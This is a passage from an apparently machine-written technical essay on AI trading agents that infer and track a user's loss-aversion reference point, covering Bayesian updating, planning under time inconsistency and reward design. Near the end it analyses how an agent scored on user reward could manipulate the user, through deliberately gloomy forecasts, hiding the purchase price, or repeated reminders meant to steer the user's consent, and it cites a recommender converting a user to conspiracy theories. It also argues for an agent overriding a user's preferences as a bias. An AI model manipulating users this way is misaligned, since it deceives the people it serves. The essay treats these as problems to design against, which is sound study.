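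A gain-seeking user with r = $20 and λ = 0.5 gives the same answers as a loss-averse user with an ordinary goal of $25. Both would want to hold this share, but they would differ on other decisions. Asking for the neutral price can distinguish them, since the first should say $20 and the second $25.

Three answers are not enough to be confident about a user's reference point. If a user picks their preferred option 81% of the time, which would explain how often the Moldovan participants repeated their choices, all three answers will match their preferences only 53% of the time. The agent can ask the user to choose again with 50 cents added to every amount, which doesn't change the predictions in the table.

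The agent should ask about the user's goal, expectation and minimum only after that. The minimum can explain a pattern that isn't in the table. A user with r = $30 who needs at least $18 takes the wide gamble in choice B but the narrow one in choices A and C, where the wide one could pay less than $18. This user measures gains and losses from the purchase price, but the agent should sell to meet the minimum.

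## Inferring and tracking a reference point from a user's choices

Users make many financial choices without an agent asking them anything, and each choice gives some evidence about r. The same choice can have several causes, so the agent has to work out how probable the choice would have been under each one.

### The likelihood of a choice

The logistic rule that Baillon and colleagues used gives the probability of each choice. This probability depends on the precision ξ and on the difference between the options' CPT values, which in turn depends on r, λ and α. If mistakes in different choices are independent, the agent multiplies the probabilities of all the choices to get their likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the agent's new belief in each combination of r, λ, α and ξ is proportional to its old belief times the likelihood. Adding up the new beliefs over λ, α and ξ gives the probability of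 each r.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning for inferring preferences from behaviour, and show that both fields arrive at this logistic form. Economists derive it by assuming that people respond to circumstances an observer can't see. A low ξ may therefore reflect information the agent lacks rather than carelessness by the user.

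Rawat and Rust also distinguish inferring preferences from imitation, in which a system copies what people did in each situation. An agent that only met familiar situations could imitate the user and ignore r. But an agent that faces new prices, new options or a change in the user's history needs r to predict what the user would want.

### Other explanations for the same choice

The main difficulty is that many combinations of parameters fit the same behaviour, and loss aversion, λ, is the parameter most easily confused with r. Because λ has no effect when every outcome is above r, Seror counted three free parameters for the status quo rule in the Moldovan data and four for each of the other rules. If every outcome is below r, λ multiplies the difference in value exactly as ξ does, so the agent can estimate only their product. It can estimate λ separately only from gambles with outcomes on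 both sides of r, and in those gambles a low λ can lead to similar choices to a high r. For example, when ξ = 1, a user with r = $20 and λ = 0.5 holds the share with probability 0.74, and a user with r = $25 and λ = 2.25 holds it with probability 0.68.

Curvature causes a similar problem. For a small gamble around a price x below r, the user's appetite for risk depends on the ratio (1 − α)/(r − x). This ratio is 0.012 both for a user with α = 0.88 who is $10 below r and for a user with α = 0.94 who is $5 below r, so their choices about small gambles around that one price can't be used to distinguish them. If the price rises by $3, the ratios become 0.017 and 0.030, so choices at several prices can be used to distinguish the two users.

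Probability weights multiply values in the CPT formula, so a choice may reflect either the weights or the values. Zhang and colleagues designed four types of question to keep this product from complicating the estimation, but they fixed the reference point, r, at zero.

Another problem arises when the agent has to learn the reward scale. Many systems learn rewards from comparisons, in which people say which of two results they prefer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves, for a common kind of reward model, that adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. Suppose the system assigns rewards of 0, 5 and 10 to share prices of $15, $20 and $25. Rewards of 100, 105 and 110 would fit the comparisons equally well. If a designer then sets the reference point at r = 0, it corresponds to $15 on the first scale but is far below every outcome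 on the second.

The same paper restores a fixed scale by adding two anchors, judgements of how likely a result is to exceed each of two set quality levels. In multi-step tasks, comparing sequences of different lengths can also help, because a constant added to every step no longer cancels out. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added artificial comparisons that reduced the problem, and the learned rewards then produced near-optimal behaviour more often. For decisions about money, the agent can avoid the problem by measuring outcomes in dollars.

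| What the agent could mistake for a different r | Choices that help to separate them |
|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Gambles entirely above or below the candidate values of r, together with gambles that straddle them |
| Curvature | Similar gambles at several price levels |
| Low precision | Repeats of nearly the same choice |
| Probability weighting | Gambles with the same probabilities but different amounts |
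| Optimism about the outcome | Gambles with stated odds |
| The zero of a learned reward scale | Outcomes in dollars, or judgements of whether a result is good enough |

The agent can find the user's reference point only if it lies within the range of values the agent considers for r. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) reports a pilot study that searched for the best-fitting r in each of 250 problems from a large collection of risky choices. The most common estimate was close to zero, and estimates tended to fall as the range of payoffs widened. The search covered only values between the lowest and highest payoff in each problem. If a user bought a share for $30 and it will move to $25 or $15, such a search could not find a reference point at the purchase price.

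### A Bayesian update for the share

Suppose the agent considers three values of r for the owner of the $20 share: the purchase price of $30, the current price of $20 and a goal of $25. It gives each a probability of one third and assumes α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, ξ = 1 and no probability weighting. The owner then decides to hold the share, which will move to $25 or $15 with equal probability.

At r = $30, the value of holding is 0.24 higher than that of selling, so the probability of holding is 1/(1 + exp(−0.24)) = 0.56. At r = $20, the value of holding is 2.58 lower, which gives a probability of 0.07. At r = $25, it is 0.74 higher, which gives 0.68. Because the prior probabilities are equal, the agent can divide each of these probabilities by their sum, 1.31, to get its new probabilities of 0.43 for $30, 0.05 for $20 and 0.52 for $25.

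After seeing the user hold the share, the agent can almost rule out the current price as the reference point, but it can barely distinguish the purchase price from the goal. To tell those two apart, it needs a choice with outcomes between $25 and $30, which would be gains relative to the goal but losses relative to the purchase price. It could offer a choice between $27 for certain and an even chance of $30 or $24.

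| Candidate r | Probability after the user holds | Probability of choosing the $30/$24 gamble | New probability if the user gambles | New probability if the user takes $27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| $20 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| $25 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

If the user gambles, for example, the agent multiplies 0.43 by 0.62, 0.05 by 0.49 and 0.52 by 0.29, then divides each product by the sum of the three. This one choice is modest evidence. Even if the user chose the gamble in four similar questions, the probability of $30 would rise only to 0.90.

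The calculation assumes that the sure $27 doesn't become the reference point. Replacing it with an even chance of $28 or $26 removes the sure amount and gives almost the same result. If the user then takes the wider gamble, the probabilities are 0.59, 0.06 and 0.35.

The inference depends heavily on the precision ξ. With ξ = 5, holding the share and then choosing the $30/$24 gamble would raise the probability of $30 to about 0.99. The meaning of ξ also depends on the unit of money. Measuring in cents instead of dollars multiplies every value by about 58, so a precision of 1 would describe an almost perfectly consistent user. The agent should estimate ξ from repeated choices or from other users.

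Fixing λ at 2.25 also makes the agent too confident. Suppose instead that a quarter of users have λ = 0.5 and the rest have λ = 2.25, whatever their r. Then the probability of r = $20 after the user holds the share is 0.17, not 0.05. Ignoring the possibility that the user is optimistic about the price has a similar effect.

In the original calculation, seeing the user hold still changes what the agent should do. Beforehand, selling would cost the user the equivalent of 20 cents on average, compared with 39 cents for holding, so the agent should sell. Afterwards, selling would cost 30 cents and holding 6 cents, so it should hold. Asking about $27 improves the estimate of r but can't change this decision, because holding is better after either answer. The answer would matter more for a future decision at a price near $27.

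### What learning systems do with r

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from a record of their actions. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to people who treat gains and losses differently. They model a person as a learner who keeps an estimate of how good each action is. After each step, the learner compares the estimate with what happened:

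surprise = reward + discounted value of the best next action − previous estimate

The method applies a prospect-theory value function to this surprise, then adjusts the function's parameters until the model's behaviour matches the person's. These are the weights and exponents for gains and losses, the discount rate and the precision of choice. The reference point is part of the value function but is not one of the learned parameters, and Ratliff and Mazumdar set it to zero in their experiments.

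The surprise already subtracts the previous estimate, so with a reference point of zero, a step counts as a gain if it turns out better than the learner expected. The model therefore has something close to an expectation-based reference point. It would fit a user who feels bad about an unexpected fall in the share price, but not one who, after months at $20, still compares the price with what they paid.

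The experiments used simulated people. In one, passengers chose whether to wait or take a ride as surge prices changed, with fares and travel times based on data from Washington, D.C. The learned behaviour was very close to the passengers' true behaviour. In another experiment, on a small grid, halving the error took nearly four times as many recorded journeys. The largest sample had 10,000 journeys, far more than the number of choices in one user's investment history.

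Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, do include r in their formula. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and scored each outcome on five features, such as progress toward the goal and the number of collisions. Simulated users compared pairs of actions with uncertain outcomes. One learning system modelled users as maximising expected utility, while the other estimated CPT parameters along with the importance of each feature.

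The CPT learner chose substantially better actions for users who followed CPT. The simpler learner did better for users who maximised expected utility, because the extra CPT parameters made learning less efficient.

The formula subtracts the reference point, r, from each outcome's reward, but the table of the simulated users' parameters lists only curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting. The results therefore support modelling risk attitudes but don't test whether a system can recover a reference point. If r is zero, how the designer codes the features also determines which outcomes are losses. For example, measuring progress from halfway along the route instead of from the start would turn some gains into losses. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

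Recommender systems have much more data to learn from. *Modeling Reference-dependent Choices with Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents ArcRec, a system that links products bought together. It builds each shopper's reference points from the products they have bought and the products linked to those, with separate reference points for attributes such as brand. ArcRec outperformed fourteen existing methods on simulated and real shopping data. But its reference points are lists of numbers inside a neural network, so better predictions don't establish that they match what a shopper would call neutral.

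An agent can also use the same reference point for every user. In *A System for Advice Provision in Multiple Prospect Selection Problems*, Azaria, Kraus and Richardson fitted one model to the choices of 52 people, assuming that everyone's reference point was their current wealth. They then used it to advise other people on five decisions between a sure payment and a gamble. In a test with 202 people, those who received the model's advice were more satisfied than those whose adviser maximised expected money, and followed the advice more often (76.5% of the time, compared with 70.8%). No outcome in this experiment was below current wealth, so using one reference point for everyone was less risky than it would be for investors with past losses.

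### Limits on learning biases and goals together

Learning the user's goals and biases from behaviour without assuming a theory of choice would be more flexible, but it requires other assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that any goal could produce the observed behaviour, given some method of planning. In the extreme case, the method produces that behaviour whatever the goal is. A user who holds the share might want to lose money and be bad at it, and no further data on their behaviour could rule this out.

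Shah and colleagues tested assumptions that make the problem manageable. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the system knows the person's goal in some of those tasks. Questions about money are close to the case with known goals, since an agent can safely assume that the user prefers more money to less. The agent can learn r and λ from the user's answers and use them in similar financial decisions. Applying them to health or work requires the stronger assumption that the user's biases are the same there.

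The experiments gave mixed results. Learning how simulated people planned sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that did the learning planned imperfectly, and its errors outweighed the gains from learning. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground that combines data with known human biases. A CPT model with an unknown r is one such compromise.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several biases and tested how well a system could infer what those people wanted. Treating a biased person as rational apart from random errors could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and relying on the prior. A model with the right type of bias but only roughly correct parameters did better than the rational model. In their version of prospect theory, losses always began at a reward of zero, so they did not test a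 model with the right form of loss aversion but the wrong reference point r.

When several rewards fit the user's feedback, an agent can keep them all and choose the action that performs best under the least favourable one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) takes this approach. In the share example, an agent that kept all three candidate reference points would sell, because holding is worth only $18.83 to a user with r = $20. An agent that instead weighted the candidates by their probabilities, updated after seeing the user hold, would keep the share. Noisy choices never rule out a candidate entirely, so a worst-case agent needs a rule for dropping improbable ones.

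### Keeping the estimate current

An estimate of r goes out of date as outcomes arrive. Pricing research has long treated a customer's reference price as changing over time, and its models differ in what a system must store. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (2024), the reference price is a running average, so each new price moves it less than the one before. Baek and colleagues use the lowest price in a recent window, and their system has to store every price in that window because it needs the next-lowest one when the lowest drops out.

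The reference price can also be a hidden state that affects behaviour but that nobody observes directly. *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) simulates customers whose hidden reference prices change with past prices. A logistic rule turns the gap between a customer's reference price and the current price into a probability of buying. Travel researchers use hidden Markov models to infer a changing hidden state from a sequence of choices. According to *A Dynamic Choice Model with Heterogeneous Decision Rules* (2020), travel models based on cumulative prospect theory are highly sensitive to the reference point.

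The tracker proposed below combines these parts with the adaptation rates and questions from earlier sections. It has not been tested. The agent stores a best estimate m of the reference point and a standard deviation s that expresses its uncertainty.

1. After an outcome x, the agent updates m by exponential smoothing, with the average adaptation rate as k. People adapt at different rates, so it also recalculates its uncertainty. If d is the standard deviation of the adaptation rate, the new s² is ((1 − k)² + d²)s² + d²(x − m)².
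2. After an answer y about the neutral price, with a typical error of e, the agent calculates w = s²/(s² + e²). The new m is m + w(y − m), and the new s² is (1 − w)s².
3. After a choice by the user, the agent multiplies the probability of each r by the likelihood of the choice.
4. While nothing happens, the agent adds a fixed amount to s² each week, because r may drift unseen.

Suppose the user has just bought 100 shares at $30, so m = $30 and s = $1. The price then falls to $20. In two experiments, Arkes and colleagues found 42% and 86% adaptation after a loss, so the agent uses k = 0.64 and d = 0.22. Its estimate m falls to $23.60, and s rises to $2.24. That uncertainty mostly comes from the agent not knowing how fast this user adapts.

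A large price change therefore makes the agent less certain, even though it has received new information. The estimate is now close to $23.32, where the better choice switches from selling to holding.

The agent should run several versions of the tracker if it doesn't know which rule the user follows. One version could keep r at a goal of $25, another could set it to the latest price, and a third could move it gradually as above. Each choice the user makes then updates both the probability of each version and the estimate within it.

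The agent should also estimate the adaptation rate together with the other parameters. *A Mathematical Reformulation of the Reference Price* (2012) criticises the common practice of first fitting the weights on past prices to part of the data and then treating the resulting reference price as known. This wastes information and gives coefficients for a misspecified model.

The agent's own trades are not evidence about the user. If it sells because it believes r is $20 and then counts the sale as the user's choice, it will confirm its own guess. A user who cancels a sale provides evidence, but one who says nothing may not have noticed the sale. As an agent takes over more decisions, it has fewer of the user's choices to learn from and has to rely more on asking questions.

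### When another question is worth asking

With a probability for each r, the agent can judge a question by expected cost instead of the largest possible regret. The expected cost of an act is its regret in money, averaged over the agent's beliefs about r. Let C be the expected cost of the better act. The agent should ask if

number of shares × (C now − average C after an answer) > cost of the interruption

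After the price falls to $20 and before it moves to $25 or $15, the expected cost is 26 cents a share for holding and 15 cents for selling, so an agent that doesn't ask the user should sell. A perfectly accurate answer would save 15 cents a share on average. An answer with a typical error of $1.50 would save about 10 cents a share, or $10 for 100 shares. If the interruption costs the user the equivalent of $2, the agent should ask when the user has 100 shares but not when the user has ten, since the answer would then save only about $1.

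Suppose the agent asks and the user gives a neutral price of $25. The estimate rises to $24.57, with a standard deviation of $1.25. Holding now has an expected cost of 3 cents per share, compared with 25 cents for selling, so the answer has changed the decision. Asking again immediately could save at most about $3 on the 100 shares, and probably less, because the user would tend to repeat any mistake.

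The value of a question then grows with time. If s² rises by 1 each week and the price stays at $20, the standard deviation is $2.36 after four weeks. Holding still has a lower expected cost than selling, 15 cents against 19 cents, but another answer would save about $11. The agent therefore has reason to ask again after a month without hearing from the user, although it had none on the day of the first answer.

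The weekly increase and the burden of an interruption are assumptions that the agent should adjust. If users' answers a month apart differ by less than the tracker predicts, r is drifting more slowly than assumed, so the agent can ask less often. The agent should also count upcoming decisions that depend on the same r, since one answer may inform several of them.

### Language-model agents

Many agents that buy and trade for people now run on large language models, which can read a user's messages as well as the record of their choices. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes how such agents use substitutes for the user's true preferences, including the prompt, earlier conversations, past behaviour and demographic information.

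A user's messages can contain good evidence about r. For example, "I'm still $10 down on this share" points to the purchase price more directly than a decision to hold does. But the user may only be repeating a figure the brokerage displays, so the agent should treat the purchase price as an unconfirmed candidate for r.

Telling a model to act as a particular kind of person is a weaker method. Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that models follow such personas inconsistently, especially when the preferences are uncommon, and may rely on stereotypes. A persona such as "a cautious investor" also doesn't specify the amount from which the investor measures losses.

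A language model's own tendencies may also affect the decision. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choices between a safe, a moderate and a risky option with equal average payoffs. Each scenario had one version about gains and one about losses. In a sports scenario, the models took the riskiest option 85.6% of the time when their team was behind and 0.8% of the time when the game was tied. The pattern reversed in a career scenario, where the models chose the safe option 87.2% of the time in the loss version and 41.6% of the time in the gain version. In a business merger scenario, choices differed little between the two versions.

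The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same kind of choice in purely mathematical form, so the wording seems to have caused it rather than the amounts. Ordinary tactics may partly explain the sports result, because a team 15 points behind with two minutes left has little to lose from an aggressive play. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

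Other measurements suggest that loss aversion in language models is weak. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to choose between sure amounts and gambles, and estimated λ between 0.88 and 1.59. They also asked the models how good or bad gains and losses would feel. When models rated each outcome separately, most rated gains as more intense than equal losses. When two of the models rated many outcomes together, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts.

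Most of the models took the sure option when it had the same average payoff as the gamble. Selling or keeping the $20 share is such a choice, so an agent built on one of these models would probably sell. Selling suits a user with r = $20 but not one with r = $30, and the agent might sell for both.

Instructions can shift these tendencies. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites 2024 work that measured cumulative prospect theory (CPT) parameters in GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo and found weaker biases than in earlier models. In that work, personas also changed how much risk the models took.

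In a safer design, the language model would only collect possible reference points from the user's messages and records, and an ordinary program would do the Bayesian update and compare the options. Developers could test whether the model's own framing affects the result by describing the same decision once as a gain from $15 and once as a loss from $30. If the user's history is the same in both cases, the agent should make the same choice.

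## Acting for a user whose reference point changes

A good estimate of r is enough for a single decision. Over several decisions, the agent also has to anticipate how r will change, because a plan that suits the user today may not suit them next week. The agent's own messages and trades can also change r, so the way developers score the agent may give it a reason to change r.

### What the agent has to remember

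Lepel and Barakat reach their result for a fixed r by showing that for any policy, however it uses the past, there is another that depends only on the current state, the time and the running total, and that gives each final total the same probability as the original policy does. With r fixed, the CPT value depends only on those probabilities, so the agent can ignore the rest of the history without lowering that value.

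When r moves, two histories with the same running total can leave the user with different reference points. Suppose two users each bought a share at $30 and r moves halfway to each new price. The first user's share rose to $36 and then fell to $20, so r is $26.50. The second user's share fell to $20 and stayed there for another period, so r is $22.50. Both users are $10 down, and both shares will next move to $25 or $15, but the agent should hold for the first user and sell for the second. The agent therefore has to store r along with the state, the time and the running total.

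The agent doesn't need this extra item if r follows a fixed timetable or always equals the current price, because it can then work out r from what it already stores. For exponential smoothing, the agent needs to store only one extra number because the formula is recursive, whereas the first-and-last-price formula is not recursive, so the agent has to store the whole list of prices.

Portfolio models show how a changing reference point affects the best investment. *Multi-period portfolio choice under loss aversion with dynamic reference point* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds that the best investment depends on the gap between the investor's wealth and their reference level, r. *Dynamic Trading with Reference Point Adaptation and Loss Aversion* (2015) derives an asymmetric V-shaped pattern in which the investor holds more stock after a gain or a loss than after a neutral result. How steeply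 the holding rises on each side depends on how far r shifts after that kind of result.

The gap that remains after r adapts helps explain the V. At the questionnaire rates Arkes and colleagues found, the user ends up $2.90 above r after a $10 gain and $5.80 below it after a $10 loss. In either position, the user is less cautious than at r. The 2015 paper uses adaptation to explain why investors take more risk with recent winnings, gamble to break even, and sell winning shares sooner than losing ones.

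A changing r doesn't always require a more complicated trading rule. *How Endogenization of the Reference Point Affects Loss Aversion* studies a model in which the investor's r depends partly on their own plans. The investor trades exactly as if r were fixed and loss aversion were lower. An agent could trade well for this investor with the fixed-r model, but it would underestimate how much a loss from a given r matters to them.

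### Judging a plan from today's reference point

Suppose a user's reference point r is the current share price of $20. This week the share will move to $32 or $15 with equal probability, and next week it will rise or fall by $5. The agent can sell now, sell after the first move, or hold until the end. The table shows the value of each plan measured from today's r.

| Plan | Value without probability weighting | Value with probability weighting |
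|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wait, then sell after a rise and hold after a fall | 0.19 | −1.26 |
| Wait, then hold after a rise and sell after a fall | −0.23 | 0.03 |
| Wait, then sell in either case | −0.18 | −0.46 |
| Wait, then hold in either case | 0.14 | −0.77 |

Without probability weighting, the best plan is to wait, then sell after a rise and hold after a fall. With r at $20, holding after a fall makes sense because it gives the user an even chance of getting back to $20. But if r adapts to 42% of the fall, it will be $17.90 by the time the agent has to act. With r at $17.90, selling has a value of −5.74 and holding −5.97, so the user now wants to sell. The plan had already allowed for a price of $15, so the user's preference changed only because r did.

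An agent can instead judge each step from the value of r at that step. Suppose r resets to the latest price after every move. Holding through next week's move would then have a value of −2.58 at any price, so the agent would sell before it. Holding through this week's move alone has a value of −0.18, so the agent sells now, while the agent that judges the whole plan from today's r waits.

Both kinds of objective appear in research on sequential decisions. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) values the outcome of a whole path, and contrasts this with "nested" methods that apply CPT at every transition. A nested method works backwards from the last step, so at each step its plan is still the best one by its own standard. The drawback is that temporary ups and downs count.

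### Three kinds of planner

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best today but will no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) describes three responses to this problem that the economist Robert Strotz distinguished in the 1950s.

A naive planner follows whatever plan looks best at the moment. In the share example, it waits, intending to hold after a fall, and then sells when the fall comes. It has carried out the plan worth −0.18, though at the start the user would have preferred to sell at once. A pre-committed planner also waits, but holds after a fall even though the user would by then rather sell. A sophisticated planner foresees that it will sell after a fall, so it sells today, because waiting is worth −0.18 and selling now is worth 0.

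The sophisticated planner gets $20 and the other two get $23.50 on average, so foresight costs this user $3.50. He and Zhou argue that there is no common standard for ranking the three types, and they cite a 1999 model by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which a sophisticated person does worse in the long run than a naive one.

Evidence that people often fail to foresee changes in their own reference points motivated *Failing to Foresee the Updating of the Reference Point* (Strub and Li, 2020), which compares loss-averse investors who follow different planning and updating rules. *Moris Simon Strub's paper published by Operations Research* (2020), a summary from Strub's university, SUSTech, lists five strategies. One investor fixes a plan at the start, two re-plan without foreseeing how their reference points will change, and two foresee the changes. Within each pair, one investor's reference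 point follows a recursive rule such as smoothing, and the other's does not.

When trading was frequent, four of the five investors soon gave up risky assets permanently. Only the investor who failed to foresee a non-recursive r kept investing throughout. Strub and Li take this as evidence that real investors behave like this one, since they don't give up on risky assets either. This evidence is indirect, because something outside the model could also keep people invested. It also doesn't justify having an agent plan naively, since the agent would then copy the investor's failure of foresight.

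### Plans that fail with a fixed reference point

Probability weighting can make plans inconsistent even if r never moves. In the last column of the table, the best plan is to wait, then hold after a rise and sell after a fall. This plan offers a likely small loss and a one-in-four chance of reaching $37, which the user overweights. But once the price has moved, the user wants to do the opposite of the plan. After a rise to $32, the chance of reaching $37 is one half, which the user underweights, so selling is worth 8.91 and holding 8.30. After a fall to $15, selling is worth −9.27 and holding −7.75.

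*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) found this reversal among 187,521 traders at an online brokerage. The brokerage made traders set a loss limit and a gain limit whenever they opened a position, but let them change both later. Most commonly, traders (46%) set the loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, which means they planned to stop early after losses. But once a position was losing money, traders most often moved the loss limit further away. When a position was making money, they most often closed it before it reached the gain limit.

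Traders may change their minds because they learn something, so the researchers also ran experiments with known odds. In the main one, 295 people could make fair 50-cent bets, some only once and others up to 26 times in a row. Among those who had to set binding limits first and then chose to bet, 84% set a smaller loss limit than gain limit. Those who decided round by round were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. The share of people who accepted the first bet was 13 percentage points higher when they could commit to a plan, so some seem to have foreseen the problem.

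Heimer and colleagues conclude that CPT fits this pattern best, and that a failure to foresee changes in r, as in Strub and Li's model, does not fit it. The share example suggests why, since a user whose r follows the price down becomes keener to sell after a fall, whereas the traders held on. But half of their positions lasted no more than 3.6 hours, and the brokerage displayed gains and losses from the opening price, so there was little time for r to change and little to prompt a change. Changes in r may matter more over months.

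### Keeping to a plan or revising it

Software can re-plan every second, so naive planning is more dangerous for an agent than for a person. *Naive Markowitz Policies* (2022) analyses an investor who wants the lowest variance for a chosen average return and re-optimises continuously. The investor ends up with a much higher target return than intended, and so much variance that the result is inefficient by the investor's own standard. The variance objective causes this, not a moving r, but an agent faces a similar danger because each revision looks like an improvement when it is made.

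Limits that the user can override do little to prevent this. In another experiment by Heimer and colleagues, 80.7% of participants who reached a non-binding limit went on to take more risk. Yet people were as willing to start betting with non-binding limits as with binding ones, so an agent that offers a non-binding limit may encourage risks the user would otherwise avoid.

Whether the agent should enforce the first plan depends on whether the user's earlier or later preferences deserve more weight. Heimer and colleagues tested this with 160 people who had already won or lost one bet. They asked each person for the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total, counting the first result. The gain limits were nearly three times as large as the loss limits, similar to the plans that others had made in advance, and the answers did not differ significantly between winners and losers. They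 conclude that the first plan is the better measure of what people want. But they had used a very similar question to elicit the plans, which may be why the answers agreed. The test also covered small bets over a few minutes, whereas a user who has spent six months getting used to a loss may have a considered reason to abandon the original plan.

An agent can at least find out why its recommendation has changed. It should store each plan with the value of r it used. When re-planning gives a different answer, it can repeat the calculation with the new facts and the old r. If the answer still differs from the plan, the facts justify a revision. If the old plan is still best, the change in r caused the new recommendation, and the agent should ask the user before departing from the plan. In the first share example, a fall to $15 with r kept at $20 still favours holding, so the agent would ask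 before it sold.

### The incentive to move the reference point

So far r has moved in response to prices. Now suppose it follows the agent's forecast, as it might for a user with an expectation-based reference point. The agent expects to sell a share for $20. If it forecasts $20, the sale has a CPT value of 0. If it forecasts $15 and then sells for $20, the sale counts as a $5 gain with a value of 4.12. An agent that learns from these scores will learn to forecast lower prices than it expects, even though the user gets $20 either way.

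For a single sale, this works only if the user doesn't feel the bad forecast itself as a loss. If the user feels it as a $5 loss, its value is −9.27, and the 4.12 from one pleasant surprise doesn't make up for it. But if the user stays pessimistic, each further sale at $20 adds another 4.12, and the total gain exceeds the loss from the third sale on.

Besides making forecasts, an agent could move r by hiding the purchase price of a losing share, announcing a plan early so that the user gets used to it, or presenting a bad offer before a fair one, as a shop can do with its promotions.

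Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add a variable for the person's cognitive state to the usual model of sequential decisions. This state covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change this state, which would include a user's r.

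In one of their examples, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob dislikes this at first and scores it −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores each further recommendation +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, just as the gloomy forecast becomes worthwhile after enough sales.

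A shorter planning horizon removes some but not all of these incentives. An agent that considers only the next sale still benefits if its forecast affects that sale. It also overlooks later harms, such as the user losing trust after several forecasts turn out too low. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about clickbait, which attracts users but later disappoints them.

### Choosing which reference point to score from

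Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent that can influence the person it serves. The table applies them to r.

| Objective | Reference point used for scoring | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | r when each result arrives | Rewards gloomy forecasts |
| Final reward | r at the end | Ignores what the user wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | r when the agent started | Holds the user to an r they may have left behind |
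| Natural shifts | r as it would have moved without the agent | Gives no credit for helping the user let go of an old price |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current r, but the agent must not alter its course | Can forbid honest bad news |
| Myopic reward | Current r, for the next step only | Still rewards influence that works at once |
| Privileged reward | An r that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
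| Unambiguous desirability | Every r the user could come to have | May permit only inaction |

Scoring from the initial r addresses the forecasting problem by removing the reward for a lower r, since the agent can't change the initial value. But the agent can still have a reason to influence the user's consent. Suppose the user must approve each sale. The agent started when r was $30, so its score favours holding, but the user has since adapted to $20 and wants to sell. The agent can raise its score by reminding the user of the $30 purchase price until they agree to hold. Carroll and colleagues describe similar behaviour, in which a system scored by a person's initial preferences steers the person back to them.

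The natural-shifts objective is more practical for investments than for most tasks. If a user's trades are small, they don't affect market prices, so the agent can estimate how r would have moved by running its tracker on those prices and leaving out its own forecasts and messages. The estimate is less reliable if the user knows about the share only through the agent, since it is unclear what they would have noticed without the agent.

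The last objective allows an act only if it is at least as good as doing nothing from every r the user could have. Among such acts, the agent must choose one that no other such act beats for some r without being worse for another. If r could be anywhere from $20 to $30 and doing nothing means holding the share, the agent may not sell for $20, because a user with r = $25 would rather hold. That user is the most reluctant seller in the range and values holding at about $20.45, so the agent may sell for $20.50. The rule protects the user from the agent's influence, but it would leave a user with r = $20 holding a share they want to sell for $20.

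Developers could also score the agent's choice by its regret, measuring every act from the same r. Selling at $20 is the best act whether r is $20 or $15, so the gloomy forecast doesn't improve the agent's score. The agent could still try to justify a mistake afterwards by changing r. If it held the share for a user with r = $20, reminding them that they paid $30 could reduce the regret from $1.17 to zero. Developers can prevent this by recording r before the agent acts or comments on the decision. They can also score forecasts separately, for accuracy alone.

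None of these methods stops the agent from influencing r. An honest forecast of $15 lowers the expectations of a user who hoped for $20, and withholding the forecast leaves them with a false hope. But a developer can make sure that the agent gains nothing by choosing its words for their effect on r.

### The case for treating the reference point as a bias

An agent may know a user's r and still have reason to disregard it. The case for doing so has four steps.

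1. What matters to the user is the money they end up with and what they can do with it.
2. A change in r can reverse the user's choice without changing any of those final outcomes.
3. A preference that reverses for this reason is therefore a mistake about what the user values.
4. The user has delegated the decision to get a better result, so the agent should correct the mistake.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) turn this idea into a method in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*. They point out that people's departures from expected utility theory distort the standard measurements of their utilities. Their method uses prospect theory to describe how clients answer and expected utility to decide what to recommend.

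Suppose a user values $50 half as much as $100, with a loss aversion coefficient λ of 2.25 and no diminishing sensitivity. An agent asks what chance of winning $100 is as good as a sure $50. If the sure $50 becomes the user's reference point r, the user asks for a 69% chance. The standard method then gives $50 a utility of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent turns down a 65% chance of $100 in favor of the sure $50. If the agent corrects for loss aversion, it gets a utility of 0.50 and accepts the gamble.

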